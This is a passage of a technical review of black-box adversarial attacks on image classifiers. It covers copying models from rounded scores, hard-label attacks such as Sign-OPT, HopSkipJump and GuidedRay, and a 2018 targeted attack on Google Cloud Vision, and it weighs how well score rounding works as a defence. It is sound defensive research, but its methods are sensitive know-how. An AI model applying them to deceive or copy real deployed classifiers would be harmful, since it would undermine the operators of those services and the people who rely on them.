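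Even when weakened by rounding, the attack by Tramèr and colleagues did far better than their best method for copying a model from labels alone. The label-only method could match a softmax regression on more than 99.9% of inputs, but it needed 26,000 queries on average, about a hundred times as many as solving equations with exact scores.

Yuan and colleagues also tested rounding to two decimals on larger networks. The copy's accuracy fell from 93.19% to 92.58% for SVHN and from 80.79% to 80.31% for CIFAR-10. On MNIST it rose from 92.03% to 96.69%, which suggests that results vary by several points between runs for reasons other than rounding. At zero decimals, the victim's output is little more than a label, yet the copies were still more than 80% accurate. However, the test at one and zero decimals covered only the two easiest datasets, so it provides little evidence about copying a CIFAR-10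 or ImageNet classifier from scores of a few bits.

Model copying still works with rounded scores because it compares the scores of very different inputs. At 2 bits, true scores of 0.20 and 0.80 for two pictures round to 0.333 and 0.667. These values are wrong, but the copy can still learn which picture scores higher for the class. A finite-difference attack, by contrast, might compare 0.2000 with 0.2002, which both round to 0.333. Training the copy also fits one network to millions of scores at once, so errors in opposite directions tend to cancel.

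Decision trees are an exception. A tree sorts each input into one of many end points, called leaves, and returns the confidence recorded there. Tramèr and colleagues used the exact confidence to recognise when two inputs had reached the same leaf. Two leaves with confidences of 0.83712 and 0.83694 become indistinguishable at three decimals. Rounding to three or four decimals severely undermined the attack on most of the trees that return class confidences, and only two of the models required rounding to two decimals. Even very mild rounding can therefore defeat an attack that depends on telling two nearby values apart.

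### Copying as a way to evade

A copy can also help an attacker avoid the rounded scores. Because the attacker knows the copy's weights, they can compute exact gradients on it, use them to make adversarial examples, and try those on the original model. Yuan and colleagues did this with copies of undefended networks. With a limit of 8 brightness steps per colour value, the adversarial examples fooled the CIFAR-10 victims 93.6% and 100% of the time. On SVHN they succeeded about 98% of the time.

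Rounding to two decimals barely hindered copying, so the adversarial examples would probably transfer nearly as well from a copy made under that defence, though Yuan and colleagues did not test this. The outcome at 2 bits is harder to predict. Adversarial examples can transfer from imperfect copies, but it is unknown how imperfect a copy of a CIFAR-10 network would be at that precision.

Yuan and colleagues needed about 120 million queries to copy an MNIST, KMNIST or SVHN network and 750 million to copy a CIFAR-10 network, which they price at $30,000 and $187,500. With 750 million queries, an attacker who sees exact scores could run nearly 800,000 untargeted SimBA attacks, at the median query count Guo and colleagues report for ImageNet. Copying is worthwhile only for someone who wants to attack a great many pictures, or who finds that rounding has made direct search take even more queries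 than copying. Once the copy exists, attacking each picture takes just one query to the original model, to check that the attack has worked.

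## Attacks that see only labels, and services that return little more

Rounding the scores doesn't change the predicted class. If the service still reports that class, an attacker who learns nothing from the rounded scores can run a hard-label attack instead. The number of queries that attack needs therefore limits how much protection rounding can give.

### Starting from the wrong side of the boundary

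A score-based attack starts at the original picture and tries to cross the decision boundary. Labels give no guidance there, because every picture near the original gets the same label. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) points out that the margin loss, which is continuous when computed from logits, becomes discontinuous when the attacker sees only the label.

Most hard-label attacks therefore start from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and move it towards the original. Zheng and colleagues define the problem as minimising the distance to the original while keeping the image misclassified. *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks* (2021) explains that the search can begin with a heavily distorted image or, in a targeted attack, with an image of the target class. The attacker then repeatedly halves the line between this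 image and the original to find the classifier's decision boundary. Ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the line's length.

Boundary Attack, one of the earliest methods, continues with a random walk. At each step, it tries a random move along the boundary and a small move towards the original, and keeps the result only if the classifier still gets it wrong. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, criticise it for relying almost entirely on random sampling and making little use of past queries.

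HopSkipJump starts from a picture on the decision boundary and tests slightly perturbed copies of it. It gives each random perturbation a plus sign if the copy fools the classifier and a minus sign if it doesn't, then averages the signed perturbations to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The attack moves the picture in that direction, then returns it to the boundary by binary search along the line to the original picture. An attacker can use the same signed averaging near a rounding threshold.

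Sign-OPT searches over directions instead of pictures. For a direction $\theta$ from the original $x$, let

$$g(\theta) = \min\left\{ r > 0 : x + r\,\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|} \text{ fools the classifier} \right\}$$

This is the distance to the boundary in that direction. It can vary smoothly with $\theta$ even though each query returns only a label, so the attacker can minimise it by following its slope. Sign-OPT's predecessor, OPT, estimates the slope by finite differences, which takes a full binary search for every new direction. Sign-OPT needs only the sign of each difference, and one query is enough for that:

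$$\mathrm{sign}\bigl(g(\theta + \epsilon u) - g(\theta)\bigr) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } x + g(\theta)\,\dfrac{\theta + \epsilon u}{\|\theta + \epsilon u\|} \text{ fools the classifier} \\ +1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The attacker changes direction slightly, to $\theta + \epsilon u$, and moves the same distance as before. If the image there fools the classifier, the boundary must be closer in the new direction. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives 200 as the typical number of random directions $u$ per estimate. If each binary search took ten queries, OPT would need about 2,000 queries for those directions and Sign-OPT would need 200.

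Under a $p = \infty$ limit, some attacks consider only directions that move every pixel value up or down by the same amount. RayS starts with all values moving up, reverses the sign for one block of values at a time, and keeps a reversal if it brings the boundary closer. The blocks shrink as the search continues. ADBA saves queries by testing two reversals at the current distance. If only one of them fools the classifier, ADBA keeps it without measuring the exact distance to the boundary for either.

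### Building a score out of labels

Ilyas and colleagues instead construct a substitute for the missing score and continue with NES. Their method accepts a ranked list of $k$ labels, or a single label when $k = 1$. For the target class $t$, they define a discrete score

$$R(x) = k - \mathrm{rank}(t \mid x)$$

which rises as the target moves up the list. Small changes to the picture rarely alter its rank, so they average the score over random disturbances $\delta$, drawn uniformly for each pixel value between $-\mu$ and $\mu$:

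$$S(x) = \mathbb{E}_\delta\bigl[R(x + \delta)\bigr], \qquad \hat S(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} R(x + \delta_i)$$

In their experiments, $m$ was 50 and $\mu$ was 0.001. With a single label, the attacker has to give every rank below first the same value, so $\hat S$ amounts to the share of disturbed copies that the classifier assigns to the target. That share can take 51 values, about as many as a 5.7-bit score. But its sampling error has a standard deviation of 0.07 when the true share is one half, roughly one quantisation step at 4 bits.

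The proxy score changes only near the decision boundary, because further inside the target's region every copy gets the target label, and further outside none does. The attack therefore starts from a photograph of the target class and stays near the boundary.

The search comes from their partial-information attack, designed for services that return scores for only a few leading classes. It moves the picture towards the original until the target class is about to drop off the list, then uses NES to raise the target's score so the picture can move closer again. It repeats these two steps in turn. The table compares targeted attacks on the same ImageNet network, with a distortion limit of 0.05.

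| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top class only | 90% | 2,700,000 |

Hiding every score except the highest multiplied the median number of queries by 4.3. Hiding that last score as well multiplied it by another 54, which is close to the 50 queries that each proxy score takes. Each proxy score therefore seems to have guided the search almost as well as the real probability did. The label-only test covered 100 pictures, against 1,000 for the other two.

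A service that returned the top class with a rounded probability would fall between the last two rows. Ilyas and colleagues did not test rounded probabilities, so its exact position is unknown.

### What the missing scores cost

Aithal and Li ran score-based and hard-label attacks on the same networks. The table shows their results for untargeted attacks on undefended networks. The query counts are averages over successful attacks, and the distortion is Euclidean length per pixel, in units of 0.0001.

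| Data and attack | Output used | Queries | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SimBA (single pixels) | Scores | 555 | 3.81 |
| CIFAR-10, Sign-OPT | Label | 30,437 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack | Label | 1,057,026 | 28.68 |
| ImageNet, SimBA (wave patterns) | Scores | 575 | 0.19 |
| ImageNet, Sign-OPT | Label | 65,320 | 1.70 |

Sign-OPT used 55 times as many queries as SimBA on CIFAR-10 and 114 times as many on ImageNet. These ratios do not cleanly measure how many queries the scores save, because the attacks stopped at very different distortions. On CIFAR-10, Sign-OPT's changes were about 30 times smaller than SimBA's, so many of its queries went into reducing distortion that was already below SimBA's. On ImageNet, its changes were nine times larger, so matching SimBA's distortion would have taken even more queries.

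Boundary Attack's count is even less informative. It took 1,055,600 queries on MNIST, almost the same as on CIFAR-10, which suggests that it ran for a fixed number of steps whether or not it needed them. However, *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) independently supports its poor ranking. It compares hard-label attacks at equal distortion and finds that OPT needs far fewer queries than Boundary Attack, and Sign-OPT fewer still.

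A hard-label attack that starts from a misclassified image has technically already succeeded. *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) therefore measures Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump only by distortion and queries, whereas it also measures Square Attack by success rate. Ignoring distortion can make label-only attacks seem to need fewer queries than score-based ones. In Aithal and Li's targeted attacks on ImageNet, Sign-OPT averaged 70,452 queries and NES, which had full access to the scores, averaged 80,577, but Sign-OPT's distortion was 13 times larger.

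### Hard-label attacks in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods need far fewer queries than the millions reported in 2018. ARS-OPT, by Xu and colleagues, adds momentum to Sign-OPT by estimating the slope at a point slightly ahead of the current direction, extrapolated from earlier steps. A second version, ARS-OPT-S, also draws its random directions from a smaller image of 56 by 56 pixels. The table gives the mean Euclidean distortion on Inception-v4, an ImageNet network.

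| Attack | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 2,000 | Targeted, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.5 | 11.7 | 79.0 | 19.5 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.2 | 8.8 | 65.2 | 16.3 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.6 | 9.3 | 65.5 | 12.7 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 25.0 | 3.9 | 59.2 | 7.4 |

For pictures of this size, Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful if its distortion is below 16.4, which corresponds to a typical change of eight brightness steps per colour value. In untargeted attacks, ARS-OPT-S brought the average distortion below this threshold within 4,000 queries, and Sign-OPT did so within 6,000. Momentum alone made no improvement in these attacks, so most of the gain came from the smaller search space. A further version, which uses gradients from two similar networks that the attacker already has, reached an average distortion of 9.9 after 2,000 queries.

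Targeted attacks with few queries remain difficult. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to the difficulty of finding a first direction that reaches the target class. Their attack randomly alters a photograph of the target class, for example by rotating or cropping it, and records whether each pixel value in the result is brighter or darker than in the original, which gives a direction of the kind RayS uses. The attack tests each direction with a single query and, once one reaches the target class, continues with RayS's search.

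The attacks could change each colour value by up to 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on ImageNet. The table shows success rates for attackers who have one photograph of the target class, although RayS doesn't use it.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 500 queries | CIFAR-10, 5,000 | ImageNet, 500 | ImageNet, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 0.1% | 8.0% | 1.4% | 6.1% |
| HopSkipJump | 3.5% | 51.8% | 15.0% | 35.5% |
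| RayS | 5.2% | 38.9% | 0% | 0% |
| GuidedRay | 14.4% | 81.0% | 17.1% | 40.2% |

The best attack failed on most ImageNet pictures even with a generous limit of 0.2, which is 51 brightness steps and four times what Ilyas and colleagues allowed. One reason is that a photograph of the target class gives a poor search direction once the attacker keeps only the signs. On ImageNet, only 10% of such directions reached the target class at any distance. GuidedRay's success rate at 5,000 queries rose to 77.4% when the attacker had 30 photographs of the target class.

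Even so, these query budgets would have looked unrealistic a few years earlier. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) claims to be the first work, as far as its authors knew, on hard-label attacks with fewer than 1,000 queries.

### One bit per class and the top label

Aithal and Li are right to equate 1-bit scores with hard labels when there are only two classes, because the class with more than half the probability is the predicted class. With three or more classes, the two outputs differ.

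A 1-bit softmax score is 1 only if the class has at least half of the total probability. Except in an exact tie at one half, at most one class can score 1, and sometimes none does. If three classes have probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, the service returns three zeros, whereas a label-only service would return the first class. Zhao and colleagues define a margin for labels that takes two values. When an attacker computes it from 1-bit scores, it also takes a middle value for pictures on which no class has a majority.

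An attacker can learn from that middle value that the original class has lost its majority before the label changes, but not that the attack has worked. If the original class has a probability of 0.48 and its rivals have 0.30 and 0.22, its returned score is 0 but it is still the predicted class. In an untargeted attack, the attacker can be sure of success only when the returned score for another class is 1.

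For a targeted attack, the attacker can run any hard-label method and count a picture as successful when the target class's score comes back as 1. The classifier assigns every such picture to the target class. But the target class now needs half of the probability, rather than just more than any other class, so the final distortion may be slightly larger than with a label.

Unlike softmax probabilities, logits don't sum to a fixed total, so 1-bit rounding can mark more than one class. If the rounding records only whether a logit is positive, logits of 3.1, 1.2 and −0.5 mark the first two classes, and the attacker can't tell which of the two scored higher. The same can happen when a service scores each label separately.

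### When to ignore the scores

With a few more bits, an attacker can see progress before the label changes. Suppose the true class's probability falls from nearly 1 to one half, where a single rival class overtakes it. On the way it crosses $2^{b-1} - 1$ rounding thresholds, not counting the one at one half.

| Bits | Thresholds before the label changes |
|---|---|
| 8 | 127 |
| 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 |
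| 1 | 0 |

At 8 bits the attacker gets frequent feedback, provided the changes to the picture are large enough. At 2 bits the only intermediate signal comes at a probability of 0.833. An attacker who can't reach that threshold from the original picture has no reason to keep trying, because a hard-label attack would work equally well at any precision.

Results on Aithal and Li's CIFAR-10 network give a rough estimate of the number of bits below which scores stop being worth using. An untargeted AutoZOOM attack with exact scores took 535 queries on average, while Sign-OPT, which uses only labels, took 30,437, or 57 times as many. By the earlier estimate for dithering, based on the mean score change, an attacker making small probes needs about 20 times as many queries at 8 bits as with exact scores, and 330 times as many at 4 bits. On these figures, using scores takes fewer queries than using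 labels at 8 bits but more at 4, with the break-even point between 6 and 7 bits.

The break-even point depends heavily on the attack. Random searches that make larger moves lose less to rounding, so scores of 4 bits or fewer could still be useful to them. For a picture on which the scores barely move, a label-only attack could need fewer queries than a score-based one even at 8 bits. The comparison also ignores distortion, and Sign-OPT's final pictures were much closer to the originals than AutoZOOM's.

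If the attacker can obtain the predicted class, rounding the scores can't make an attack need more queries than the best hard-label method. Hard-label attacks also fooled Costa and Pinto's 8-bit CIFAR-10 network, although with larger distortion. If rounding makes the leading classes tie and the service reports no separate label, the attacker can treat a tie as a failure and search for an image for which one class scores highest.

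The limit is less reassuring for an attacker with too few queries for a hard-label attack. With 1,000 queries, GuidedRay succeeded on 31.3% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 24.6% of ImageNet pictures. If a score-based attack would succeed on nearly all of them within the same budget, rounding that forces the attacker to use labels would protect most of the pictures. With unlimited queries, it would mainly delay the attacker.

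Random noise added to the scores can change the label itself, so it is not subject to the same limit. When Aithal and Li added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, the success rate of untargeted Sign-OPT on CIFAR-10 fell from 100% to 2.41%, while Boundary Attack still succeeded on 98% of pictures. In their hard-label tests, they let the noise change the predicted class, so ordinary users would also get wrong labels for some pictures near the boundary. Rounding avoids this problem if the service reports the class separately.

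### What services return

Xu and colleagues say that cloud vision services and biometric systems often reveal only the final decision. Liu and colleagues likewise say that commercial systems suppress their confidences, and they cite privacy rules and the limits of mobile devices as reasons. In 2018, however, Ilyas and colleagues described services with three quite different kinds of output:

| Service | Output in 2018 |
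|---|---|
| Clarifai's detector of unsuitable images | One probability |
| Google Cloud Vision | A varying number of labels, each with a confidence score |
| Google Photos | Labels without scores |

These descriptions show that "returns scores" can mean different things, though they are several years old and the companies may have changed their formats since. Clarifai's detector had only two classes, so its one number contained all the information a score-based attacker could use. By the argument above, rounding that number to one bit would have turned it into a label.

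Google Cloud Vision was harder to attack than a research classifier. It had thousands of possible labels, with no public list of them, and returned scores for at most ten, so an attacker couldn't use the score of a target label that wasn't returned. The scores did not add up to 1 and seemed to be neither probabilities nor logits, so taking their logarithms wouldn't recover the differences between logits.

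Ilyas and colleagues attacked the service with their partial-information method. They chose a photograph of skiers, which the service labelled "skiing" and "ski", and set "dog", a label absent from the original output, as the target. Starting from a photograph of a dog, they made the picture more like the skiing photograph while keeping "dog" among the returned labels. In the final picture, no colour value differed from the skiing photograph by more than 0.1, or about 25 brightness steps. People would still see skiers, but the service's first label was "dog", at 91%. Ilyas and colleagues describe this as the first targeted attack on the service. It is a single example from 2018, so it is weak evidence of how the service would respond today.

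The service's demonstration page listed nine labels for the altered picture, including "snow" at 84%, "winter" at 67% and "glacial landform" at 50%. The scores evidently didn't have to add up to a fixed total, as softmax probabilities do, so the score for "dog" could rise without lowering the score for "snow". Rounded to one bit, all nine scores would have been 1, and they wouldn't have shown that "dog" came first.

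The page showed whole percentages, which are slightly coarser than 8-bit scores, but the service may have sent more digits to programs that called it directly.

A service could also return a word or a grade instead of a number. Five levels, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", would be equivalent to about 2.3 bits, and four grades of severity to 2. The arithmetic for evenly spaced scores wouldn't apply directly, because an operator would probably choose the boundaries between levels to suit the people who act on the output. If three of the five levels covered probabilities above 0.9, the output would be precise for confident predictions and coarse for the rest. How often an attacker saw a change would therefore depend on where the boundaries lay as well as on the number of levels.
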